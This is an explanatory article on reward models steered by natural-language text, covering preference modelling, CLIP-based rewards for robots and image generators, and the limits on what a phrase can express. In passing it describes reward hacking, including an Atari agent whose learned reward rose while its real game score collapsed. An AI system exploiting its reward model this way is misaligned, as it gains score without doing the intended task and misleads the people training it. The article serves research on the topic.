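# Reward models steered by natural language, and how far words can move them

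## What a reward model is and how text can enter it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's behaviour, such as an answer to a question or a movement of a robot arm. Developers use the score to train the system or to pick the best of several outputs. Most reward models compute the score from the behaviour and the situation alone. Some also take a steering text, which describes what should score highly and can be a phrase, a written principle, a list of criteria, or a document of many pages. Editing this text may change what the system learns without the need to collect new data. Researchers have built such models since at least 2018, but how reliably a change in wording moves the score in the intended direction is still an open question.

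### Policies and rewards

The idea of a reward comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, though strictly a policy is a rule that turns everything the system has seen and done so far into probabilities for its next action. The policy acts and receives a reward, an algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and the loop repeats. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a cart that has to balance a pole. The reward is 1 for every time step in which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on its track.

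A programmer can write that rule in one line. Reward models are for tasks where nobody can write such a rule, such as producing a good summary or a tactful email. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out the approach: people give feedback on behaviour, a model learns from the feedback what they approve of, and the policy then trains against the model. This separates what the system should achieve from how it achieves it. Steering text, where there is any, affects what the system should achieve.

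The loop is shorter for language models. The policy receives a prompt x and writes a response y, and the whole response gets a single reward r(x, y). The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the response.

### How comparisons become numbers

People generally do poorly when they have to hand out numerical rewards directly, as Leike and colleagues note. Developers therefore mostly collect preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label saying which is better. To get from pairs to numbers they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that A's chance of beating B is A's share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is written as e^r, the formula becomes

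P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give 50%. A gap of 1.1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.33), or about 75%.

To train the reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number. They then adjust the weights to minimize the loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), over all the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.29 if the chosen response scores 1.1 higher than the rejected one and 1.39 if it scores 1.1 lower, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly influence the weights most.

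Only the differences between scores matter. Adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. This matters when text is added, because a text can raise all the scores by the same amount and appear to have had an effect even though the probabilities are the same.

### What developers do with the number

The simplest use is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. A new steering text takes effect immediately, because rescoring the same n responses with it may change which one scores highest. But selection is limited to what the policy wrote, so if all n responses are long, a steering text that asks for brevity cannot produce a short one, however it is worded.

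Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The algorithm makes a response more likely if it scored above the average and less likely if it scored below. Left alone, this can drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to score highly, so developers subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting policy (the reference policy). The policy then trains to maximise

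average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference).

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference, averaged over responses the current policy writes. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. If two responses are equally likely under the reference, a reward gap of 1.1 therefore becomes odds of 3 to 1 when β is 1, and about 60,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. Real training runs usually stop short of that solution, but they move towards it. A mild preference in the scorer can therefore become a near certainty in the policy, even if the writer of the steering text didn't intend it.

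Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves much further from the reference policy than best-of-n selection does. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists an upper bound of log n − 1 + 1/n on the KL divergence of best-of-n from that policy, which is about 1.8 for n = 16. Both methods are vulnerable to reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A larger n makes it easier to find responses that exploit the reward model's errors, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games, in which an agent was trained against a frozen reward model. The model's score for the agent kept rising while the agent's real score in the game collapsed.

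### Adding the text

A reward model of the ordinary kind has one set of preferences, distilled from whatever its labellers liked. *One Model for All* (2026) describes the standard pipeline as a commitment to a single average preference that the developer chose. Anyone who wants a different one has to gather new labels and train again. The alternative is to make the steering text c an input, so that the reward becomes r(x, y, c). The Bradley–Terry formula carries over with c in both terms:

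P(A beats B, given c) = σ(r(x, A, c) − r(x, B, c)).

Steering succeeds when replacing c with c′ reorders the responses as the writer of c′ intended. For example, suppose the prompt asks how vaccines work, response A is two sentences long, and response B is two pages long. Under the text "prefer the shorter answer", A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.9. The writer then changes the text to "prefer the more thorough answer".

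If the scores become 3.0 for A and 1.9 for B, the gap is still 1.1, so the new text hasn't changed the preference between them. If they become 1.5 and 1.3, A's chance of winning falls from 75% to 55%, but A still scores higher and best-of-n would still return the two-sentence answer. The new text has its intended effect only if B scores higher than A, for example 1.5 against 0.4.

Changing the text can also change the order of responses when it shouldn't. Suppose a third response, C, is as long as B but full of errors. B should score higher than C under both texts, since neither text makes errors desirable. If the word "thorough" makes C score higher, the change of text has had a side effect, meaning that it changed the reward for a quality the text did not mention.

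The definition depends on what the writer meant, which no formula contains. This hardly matters for "shorter", but two careful readers may well rank the same responses differently for "more respectful", and whether a scorer succeeds then depends on which reading is used. Formal measures of steering therefore have to use some proxy for the writer's intention.

### Three families

Reward models that accept text come in three families. All of them compute some version of r(x, y, c), but their training leads them to use c in quite different ways.

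| Family | Where the text enters | What training taught the model to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity scorer | Through a text encoder, which turns it into a vector. The score is how closely that vector points the same way as the vector for the behaviour, usually an image | Match pictures with their captions, so the text works as a description |
| Principle-following reward model | In the model's input, next to the prompt and the response | Score by the written principle, learned from examples in which the principle decides the label |
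| Prompted judge | In the prompt of a general language model, as an instruction | Continue text and follow instructions of every kind, of which grading is one |

The usual similarity scorer is a model in the style of CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-caption model. Learning to match captions doesn't teach such a model that one picture is better than another. That judgment comes from the developer, who chooses to treat a good match as a high reward.

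A principle-following reward model takes one more input than an ordinary one. In *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), the ordinary model reads the user's prompt and the assistant's response, then produces a score. The principle-following model also reads a field headed "Judging Principles" before it produces the score. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a later design that reads a principle and several candidate responses, writes out its reasoning, and then gives scores and a ranking. Its stated aim is to work on principles that were absent from training.

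Lambert reprints an early and much-copied prompt for a prompted judge from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. The prompt instructs a language model to judge two answers impartially, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, not favour an answer for its length or position, and give a verdict of A, B or tie. This verdict still has to be converted into a number. *GRAM* (2025) contrasts models that output a score for one response with language models that predict the label of the better of two, and derives a reward between 0 and 1 from the second kind. Sun and colleagues use a similar method to label their training data, subtracting the log-probability of one label from that of the other. Because language models often favour a particular position, they repeat the comparison with the responses swapped and average the two results.

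The line between the last two families is blurry. *RewardAnything* writes out its reasons much as a judge does, but it belongs with the principle-following models because it was trained on rankings made according to stated principles. A prompted judge may never have been trained on the particular text it is given.

### Text read at every scoring and text used once

A written principle can shape a reward model without being one of its inputs. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known example. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles and gave a language model multiple-choice questions, each containing a prompt, two responses and one principle. The model's answers became preference pairs about harmlessness. The researchers then trained a reward model on these pairs and human labels about helpfulness. The trained reward model received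 only a prompt and a response.

Training has built the principles into the weights, so in the notation above the reward is again r(x, y). Changing the constitution doesn't affect the scores until someone relabels the data and retrains the model. Sun and colleagues contrast this with their own reward model, which takes its principles as input every time it scores an answer. When their policy began ending its answers with self-praise, they wrote a principle against it and kept using the same reward model.

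Both arrangements can occur in one system. The language model that does the labelling in Constitutional AI is a prompted judge. New instructions can change its next verdict, but they cannot change how a reward model already trained on its earlier verdicts scores a response. Similarly, the policy in most systems never receives the steering text, and reinforcement learning builds whatever effect the text had into the policy's weights.

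### The hope that language would cover the unfamiliar

Rewards conditioned on text are older than today's chatbots. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) rewarded an agent for following instructions to arrange coloured blocks in a small grid world. They trained a network to estimate whether a state of the grid fulfils an instruction, which replaced the software a programmer would normally write to check every admissible instruction against every arrangement of blocks. The positive examples were instructions paired with arrangements that fulfilled them, and the negative examples were states the agent had reached. The agent earned a reward of 1 whenever the estimate exceeded one half.

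One task had 990 possible instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on an exact, hand-programmed reward. It reached 60% with 8,000 examples and needed more than 100,000 for its best performance.

Leike and colleagues cite this work when they propose rewards conditioned on natural-language instructions. They also suggest that language might help with distributional shift. A learned model gives meaningful predictions mainly on inputs like those in its training data, but a reward model has to judge behaviour that no one has seen before. If the training data were "reasonably dense in the space of natural language paragraphs", they suggest, unfamiliar inputs might become very rare. They warn, however, that a reward model's internal representations might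 not correspond to short expressions in ordinary language without training to make them do so.

In the grid world the condition held almost trivially, since the agent in that 99.5% result had trained on all 990 instructions, but no training set can include every instruction in English. A scorer needs to have learned how a sentence changes the ordering of responses, and for that its data would have to be dense in combinations of text, behaviour and verdict. Large language models have since trained on so much text that few ordinary sentences are wholly new to them, but that familiarity is not enough. For example, a model may have seen the word "terse" in thousands of novels but never in a comparison that the terse answer won.

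If this hope is right, a scorer should follow a principle from outside its training data about as well as one from inside it, and should do nearly as well when a principle is paraphrased or negated. If it is wrong, principles should have less control over the scores as their words and ideas get further from the training data. This loss of control could be hard to notice, because the model returns a number for any text.

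## Scoring behaviour by its similarity to a phrase

The 2018 grid-world reward model had to learn each instruction from examples made for the task, whereas a similarity scorer such as CLIP has already learned many words from the captions it trained on. CLIP (2021) has two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length.

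### From captions to a reward

Each step of CLIP's training takes a batch of pictures with their captions and computes the cosine between every picture vector and every caption vector. The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The update raises the cosine of each picture with its own caption and lowers its cosine with the other captions. For picture i, the loss is

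−log( e^(cos(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(cos(i, j)/τ) ),

where cos(i, j) compares picture i with caption j, and the temperature τ sets how much small differences count. A second term does the same with pictures and captions exchanged. If a picture's own caption has a cosine of 0.30 and a wrong caption has 0.25, a temperature of 0.01 turns the gap into odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1. CLIP can therefore do well in training with cosines that all lie in a narrow band. As with Bradley–Terry scores, the level means little by itself.

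Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine as a reward without training CLIP any further. Let s be the image encoder's vector for a picture of the current state, and g the text encoder's vector for a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", both scaled to length 1. The reward is then

R(s) = s · g.

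The difference in score between two states is (s₁ − s₂) · g, where s₁ and s₂ are the vectors of their images and g is the vector of the phrase. A new phrase with vector g′ reverses their order only if (s₁ − s₂) · g′ has the opposite sign. Rewording therefore changes the difference in score only as far as it moves the text vector in directions in which the images differ. Some rewordings barely move it. For example, a phrase and its negation can have similar vectors.

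### The training loop

Rocamonde and colleagues compute the phrase's vector once, before training begins. The loop then repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and the software stores what happened without a reward.
2. The simulator renders each stored state as an image.
3. CLIP's image encoder turns a batch of these images into vectors, and the software takes the cosine of each one with the phrase vector.
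4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, using the cosines as rewards.

The researchers first tried this on two classic exercises, one of which is balancing a pole on a cart. The standard version ends the episode when the pole falls, so any positive reward teaches the policy to keep the pole up, whatever the phrase, because longer episodes collect more reward. The researchers removed this rule so that the policy had to learn from the phrase. Policies still reached 100% success at most settings.

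The other task is to get a car to the top of a mountain. Training failed with the standard, very plain graphics but succeeded after the researchers added realistic textures to the car and the mountain. They suggest that CLIP's rewards are better for images closer to the photographs it was trained on. If so, the rewards depend on how familiar CLIP is with images like those of the behaviour, as well as with the text.

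### A second phrase as a reference point

A picture of a kneeling robot also shows a floor, a background and a camera angle, all of which affect the cosine. Rocamonde and colleagues try to discount the irrelevant parts with a second phrase, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. For "a humanoid robot kneeling" the baseline is "a humanoid robot". They call this goal-baseline regularisation. Let b be the baseline's vector, also of length 1, and let proj(s) be the point nearest to s on the straight line through b and g. The reward is

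R(s) = 1 − ½‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how far to move the state vector towards the line before comparing it with the goal.

At α = 0 the projection drops out. Since s and g have length 1,

1 − ½‖s − g‖² = 1 − ½(1 + 1 − 2 s·g) = s · g,

which is the plain cosine. For other values it helps to split the distance to the goal into two parts. Let a be the distance from proj(s) to g along the line, and h the distance from s to the line. These are at right angles, so by Pythagoras

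R(s) = 1 − ½(a² + (1 − α)²h²).

Raising α discounts h, the part of the picture unrelated to the difference between the two phrases. At α = 1 only a counts.

An example in three dimensions shows how much this can matter. Take b = (1, 0, 0) and g = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and suppose the third coordinate describes the background. State C = (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) has a striking background. State D = (0.95, 0.25, 0.187) has a plain one and lies much nearer the baseline. Their plain cosines are

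C · g = 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 and D · g = 0.76 + 0.15 = 0.91,

so D gets the higher reward. Under full projection, the nearest point to C on the line is (0.8, 0.6, 0), which is g itself, so a = 0 and the reward is 1.00. The nearest point to D is (0.92, 0.24, 0). This gives a² = 0.12² + 0.36² = 0.144 and a reward of 0.93. C now scores higher, and the order changes at an α of about 0.5.

That's an improvement if the third coordinate holds the background, because C is then the better state. But if the coordinate shows that the robot is kneeling in mid-air, the projection has hidden a serious fault. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the line may miss something relevant, so they treat α as a tunable setting, and they found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

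A slightly older method, ZeST, subtracts a starting point from the picture as well as from the goal. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, proposed it for robot arms. Its difference-vector reward is

R = sim(s_t − s₀, g − g₀),

where s_t is the vector of the current picture, s₀ that of the first picture in the episode, and g₀ that of a description or image of the starting condition. The function sim is a measure of similarity, such as the cosine or one based on straight-line distance. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, write the version for phrases as a dot product and use the opposite instruction for g₀, for example "open microwave" when the goal is "close microwave". Multiplied out, it becomes

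(s_t − s₀) · (g − g₀) = s_t · g − s_t · g₀ − s₀ · (g − g₀).

The last term is constant within an episode, so the first picture only shifts every score by the same amount. The states' ranking depends only on the score for the wanted phrase minus the score for its opposite. With b as g₀, that difference is 0.20 for C and −0.04 for D, so C ranks above D, as it does under full projection.

In a simulated kitchen with five tasks, Cui and colleagues got their most accurate scores from difference vectors, both for goals given as pictures and for goals given in words. Cosine similarity worked best for pictures and straight-line distance for words. Adeniji and colleagues, however, found that the scores from ZeST and from two scorers trained on video were very noisy over expert demonstrations, where they should rise steadily. Since a policy can exploit such noise, they used text-based rewards only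 for early practice and then trained on a hand-written reward.

In another experiment, snippets of Shakespeare replaced sensible instructions during the practice phase. Without a separate bonus for exploring new situations, the two groups of policies later learned to pick up a cup about equally well, but with the bonus, the Shakespeare group did much worse. A reward computed from text can therefore help a policy even if the text has nothing to do with the task, so a policy's success is weak evidence that the meaning of the words steered it.

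### Eight poses for a humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues' main experiment is better evidence, because only the phrase differed between tasks. They trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, each specified by one phrase beginning "a humanoid robot". All the runs used plain cosine similarity (α = 0), and the phrases were the first ones they tried.

| Rest of the phrase | Success rate |
|---|---|
| "kneeling" | 100% |
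| "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
| "standing up" | 100% |
| "standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| "standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| "standing up on one leg" | 0% |
| "standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |

For each pose, the researchers took the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. One of them then watched 100 episodes and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. A single rater who knows the hypothesis is not ideal, but poses such as the splits are easy to recognise.

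The failures probably have different causes. The humanoid's feet are round, so it may be physically unable to stand on one leg. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers conjecture that CLIP cannot detect such small differences. Adding "with both arms raised" to "standing up" changed the reward enough to produce a new pose, while adding "with its arms crossed" did not. Neither further work on the phrases nor the baseline method brought a major improvement for the three failed poses.

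On the kneeling task, the largest publicly available CLIP model gave a success rate of 100%, while three smaller ones gave 0%. Rocamonde and colleagues also had a person label images as kneeling or not, then measured how far each model's reward was from those labels using the EPIC distance. For such yes-or-no goals, this distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between reward and label. It is 0 for perfect correlation and 0.71 for none. The distance shrank smoothly as the models grew, whereas the success rate jumped suddenly. A reward model can therefore improve a good deal before the policy trained on it starts to succeed.

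Appearance affected the success rate here too. The kneeling policy succeeded 36% of the time with the simulator's original colours. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

### Describing the finished state

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned CLIP's cosines into a reward of either 0 or 1. They compared each picture with the goal phrase and with a fixed set of other goals from the same environment. The probability of the goal was

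p = e^(s·g/τ) / Σₖ e^(s·gₖ/τ),

with the sum running over all the phrases, and the reward was 1 if p exceeded a threshold. This resembles the comparison that CLIP learned in training, but it makes the reward depend on the alternatives. Suppose the goal has a cosine of 0.30, three other goals have 0.27, 0.25 and 0.25, and τ is 0.02. Then p is 0.72, which passes a threshold of one half. If the list also contains a near-synonym of the goal with a cosine of 0.30, p falls to 0.42 and the reward becomes 0, for the same picture and the same phrase.

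Baumli and colleagues trained policies that receive the goal as text, some in a simulated house and some on an emulated Android phone. The policies trained only on CLIP's reward, but their true reward on held-out goals rose with it. A gap between the two rewards remained, though the true reward didn't collapse during the training they ran. Increasing the scorer from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made it more accurate and improved the policies. This agrees with the humanoid result, in a different setting and with other CLIP models.

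On the phone, where the task was to open a named app, they compared four templates for the goal:

- "Open [TASK]"
- "Open the [TASK] app"
- "Screenshot of [TASK]"
- "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android"

The more descriptive templates gave better policies. The researchers reason that captions usually describe what a picture shows, so a description of the finished state suits CLIP better than an action verb. This is plausible, but changing "Open" to "Screenshot of" also names the kind of picture, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, wordings that mean the same thing to the person setting the task can produce quite different rewards.

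### What replaced plain CLIP

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 reward models for robots. Most of the early ones used a pretrained model to measure how well a picture matched a description. Many recent ones have been trained on robot videos that include failures and partial successes, so they learn to evaluate behaviour as well as recognise what a picture contains.

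Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, keep frozen image and text encoders but replace cosine similarity with a small trained network that estimates progress from the instruction and the video up to the present frame. For a successful demonstration with T frames, the target at frame t is t/T. For a video that doesn't match the instruction, the target is 0 throughout. They also imitate failures by playing part of a video backwards, so that a robot picking up a cup appears to drop it, and they lower the target accordingly.

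They compared ReWiND with older scorers on 17 simulated tasks absent from training. In successful demonstrations, the reward should rise over time. Its correlation with time was 0.83 for ReWiND, 0.01 for RoboCLIP (which compares a video with a description) and −0.03 for LIV, an image-and-language scorer pretrained on kitchen videos. Training LIV on the demonstrations raised its correlation to 0.55. Liang, Lin and colleagues warn that any score that grows with time would pass this test, so ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts is a more informative test. ReWiND's ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the true order, compared with 0.47 for the retrained LIV and zero or less for RoboCLIP and the original LIV.

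Zhang and colleagues also wrote three extra wordings for each task, such as "shut the door" for "close the door". ReWiND's average rank correlation with progress was 0.74 across the wordings. It fell to 0.52 when they left out the extra instructions that a language model had written for the training data. RoboCLIP's results hardly varied with the wording, but its correlation was zero under all of them, so this stability did not make its scores useful.

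Two newer scorers adapt a whole vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together and can answer questions about them. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained one to grade a finished attempt from 1 to 5. Most robot recordings show successes, so they created examples of failure and partial progress by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short.

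| Scorer | What turns picture and text into a score | How training uses text that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine | A fixed formula | Captions of other pictures get a lower cosine |
| ReWiND | A small trained network on frozen encoders | Unrelated videos get zero progress |
| RoboReward | A retrained vision-language model | Altered instructions for the same video get lower grades |
| Robometer | A retrained vision-language model with added outputs | A video of another task loses the comparison and gets zero progress |

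Lee and colleagues tested how much the altered examples helped. On their benchmark of 2,831 attempts, a model trained without them was off by 1.45 grades on average. Adding altered instructions reduced the error to 1.08, and adding shortened videos as well reduced it to 0.85. However, much of the benchmark was made with the same procedure as the altered examples, though people had checked the labels. On the portion with natural failures, the error was 0.80 without the altered examples and 0.81 with them.

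The larger RoboReward model had an error of 0.67, lower than any general-purpose model tested. When used as the reward for training a real robot arm, it raised success from 5% to 50% on moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer. On the same tasks, success reached 75% and 90% with rewards given by a person, and 10% and 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics.

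Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, combined progress estimates with preference pairs. Their model compares two videos under one instruction and learns which fulfils it better, so it can use failed attempts even when nobody has labelled their progress. Some pairs show different tasks, and the preferred video is the one that matches the instruction. On a real robot, training with Robometer raised success on a simple task from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward reached 55%. The researchers attributed the difference to RoboReward often giving the maximum score for an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object.

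### Whether the newer scorers follow the instruction

A scorer can reject an unrelated task and still miss a small change in the instruction. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a test of this with Robometer, in which researchers rescored 3,584 recorded attempts at opening a particular drawer, changing only the instruction. Under "pick up the cup", the average probability of success correctly fell below 2% for every kind of attempt.

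Naming the other drawer, by contrast, raised the scores of attempts that had opened the drawer originally requested and hardly changed the scores of those that had opened the other one. The researchers then subtracted each attempt's score under the second instruction from its score under the first. This difference should be larger for attempts that opened the right drawer. But when a right attempt was paired at random with a wrong one, the right attempt had the larger difference only 19% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so changing the words had moved the reward in the wrong direction. The researchers conclude that training would need examples of the same action on different objects. Robometer was trained on videos of different tasks, and a model can often detect a mismatch between whole tasks without knowing which of two drawers the instruction means.

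Other scorers have this problem too. The tests in *RoboValue* (2026) change the object, the action, the placement or a constraint in an instruction, one at a time. Some scorers gave the original and the altered instruction the same score. Others, including Robometer and the general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.5, gave different scores, but the score wasn't consistently higher for the instruction that the robot had carried out.

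The opposite fault is a reward that changes when the meaning stays the same. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 robot recordings with about nine paraphrases each and counted how often one recording received both a failing and a passing grade. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave both grades to 15% of recordings when the paraphrases used synonyms, 20% when they rearranged the sentence, and 30% when they turned an action into a description of the finished state or the reverse. Most models showed a similar pattern, so Baumli and colleagues' observation about templates still applies to models far more capable than CLIP. The smaller RoboReward model did so for only 3%, 7% and 9% of recordings. Training on robot grades evidently helps with paraphrase, though it did not stop RoboReward from rewarding the wrong object.

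### Scorers for generated images

In robotics, the same instruction usually sets both the policy's task and what the scorer rewards. In image generation, these can be separate texts. One kind of scorer takes the generator's prompt, such as "a fox in the snow", and checks whether the image matches it. The plain CLIP cosine can do this. ImageReward and PickScore, two scorers from 2023, also take the prompt and the image, but they were trained on people's choices between images. In the notation r(x, y, c), their text input is the prompt x, and there is no steering text c. A developer who wants less cluttered images can add that preference to the prompt, but this changes what the generator is asked to make as well as how the image is scored.

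Other scorers take a text that names the quality to judge. CLIP-IQA, for example, compares an image with "Good photo." and "Bad photo." and turns the two cosines into a score. With "Bright photo." and "Dark photo." it scores brightness instead. As in ZeST, the ranking depends on the difference between two opposite phrases. The developer can change the standard without changing the prompt, but the score no longer shows whether the image contains a fox, so a system that needs to judge both quality and content has to combine two scores. Some robotics researchers are also separating the quality from the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues list a method called Freeform Preference Learning, in which people compare attempts by qualities they name themselves.

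## What a similarity score cannot express

The humanoid that Rocamonde and colleagues trained learned to kneel from one phrase but never learned to cross its arms from another. Perhaps CLIP never learned what crossed arms look like. The reward formula may also be unable to express some distinctions, in which case more training data would not help. Much of the research on CLIP's weaknesses is a debate over which explanation is right.

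### One vector per phrase

For any behaviour y and text c, the cosine reward is

r(y, c) = f(y) · g(c),

where f(y) and g(c) are the vectors of the behaviour and the text, each with d numbers (512 in the smaller CLIP models). However large the text encoder is, it has to compress the phrase into these d numbers before the phrase meets any behaviour. After that, the text affects the reward only through the direction of one vector.

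Suppose we write the rewards in a table, with a row for every behaviour and a column for every text. Each entry is a dot product of two vectors of d numbers, so the table has rank at most d. Some set of at most d columns therefore determines the rest, each of which is a weighted sum of the columns in that set, with the same weights in every row. If d were 2, the columns for "kneeling" and "standing up" could determine all the others. The reward for "standing up, with its arms crossed" might then be 0.9 times the reward for standing plus 0.1 times the reward for kneeling, in every picture. Two pictures that scored the same for standing and for kneeling would also score the same for crossed arms, even if only one of them showed crossed arms.

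With 512 numbers the restriction is much weaker, and a reward model only has to get the order of the scores right. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025), which deals with databases of facts, builds on a classic result that also applies here. If each text fits at most c behaviours, vectors of 2c + 1 numbers can score those behaviours above all the others, however many others there are. For texts that fit two behaviours each, five numbers are enough. One way is to give each behaviour a position t on a line and the vector (1, t, t², …, t^(2c)), scaled to length 1. The text's vector then holds the coefficients of a polynomial that is positive only around the wanted positions. But the gaps between the scores may be tiny, and ordinary training may never find such vectors.

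The demands grow if the gaps must have a minimum size. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove this for search engines that compare one vector per query with one vector per document. Their proof uses only dot products of vectors of length 1, so it also holds for steering texts and behaviours. Suppose that for every choice of k behaviours out of n, some text should score those k at least 2γ above the rest. The text vectors for two different choices must then lie at least 2γ apart, and a sphere has room for only so many of them:

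(number of ways to choose k from n) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

For 1,000 behaviours out of 10,000 and a gap of 0.2, this requires d to be at least 1,354. CLIP's cosines usually lie closer together, but even a gap of 0.05 requires 875, which is more than 512. However, the theorem requires a text for every choice of 1,000 behaviours, and in almost all of these choices the behaviours have nothing in common that a sentence could describe. It proves that there are orderings no text can produce, but it doesn't identify one that a developer would want.

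Weller and colleagues also ran a test that is more informative about real models. It has 46 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X", each with two right answers. Vectors of only 12 numbers can solve it if an optimiser sets them freely. The embedding models tested use up to 4,096 numbers, yet the best one found fewer than 60% of the right answers with its top two guesses. The embedding models therefore failed well before reaching the limit set by vector size. Lack of training on such questions doesn't fully explain the failure either, since further training on similar ones hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received all the descriptions and questions in one prompt, answered every question correctly.

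### How often a new phrase reverses a comparison

We can also use the formula to estimate how far a rewording can move the rewards. A new phrase vector g′ reverses a comparison if D · g and D · g′ have opposite signs, where D = f(y₁) − f(y₂). Let θ be the angle between g and g′.

Only the part of D that lies in the plane of g and g′ affects the signs of D · g and D · g′. In that plane, the directions with D · g > 0 fill a half circle centred on g, and the directions with D · g′ > 0 fill the same half circle turned by θ. A comparison reverses when D lies in one half circle but not the other, and these directions form two wedges, each with angle θ. If D is equally likely to point in any direction, the share of comparisons that reverse is therefore 2θ / 2π = θ/π.

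| Cosine of the two phrases | Angle | Share of comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% |
| 0.80 | 37° | 20% |
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| −1 | 180° | 100% |

If a phrase and its negation have a cosine similarity of 0.95, replacing one with the other reverses about 10% of comparisons. The writer of the negation wanted to reverse nearly all comparisons between a behaviour that has the named property and one that lacks it. A paraphrase with the same cosine also reverses about 10%, but it should reverse none.

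Real behaviours differ more in some directions than in others. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share becomes arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between D · g and D · g′. Let u be the direction that the two phrases share and w the direction in which they differ. At a cosine of 0.95, equal spread gives the 10% above. The share drops to 2% if the standard deviation along w is one fifth of that along u, and rises to almost 49% if it is six times that along u.

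The assumption probably fails for negation. "A table with a cup" and "a table with no cup" both mention a cup, so the direction they share, u, may represent cups. Pictures with and without a cup would then differ mostly along u, and the picture with the cup would get the higher reward under both phrases.

A developer can avoid this by negating the vector outside the encoder. The reward −f(y) · g("a cup") reverses every comparison exactly, because −g("a cup") points in the opposite direction to g("a cup"). But the developer has to separate the negated part of the phrase by hand, since a minus sign in front of "a table with a cup" would penalise the table too.

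### Word order

ARO, a benchmark with more than 50,000 cases, tests whether a scorer distinguishes "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". Each case in its two main parts pairs a picture with two captions, one right and one with the objects of a relation or their attributes swapped. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP gave the right caption the higher score in 63% of cases for relations and 62% for attributes, where guessing gives 50%. Another part pairs each picture with the right caption and four scrambled versions of it. CLIP scored the right caption highest 46% of the time on one set of pictures and 59% on another, where guessing gives 20%.

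The researchers attribute this to the training task. The other captions in a batch rarely contain the same words in a different order, so knowing which words occur is nearly enough to pick the right caption. To check this, they scrambled the words within every caption in two standard search tests, and most models lost little accuracy.

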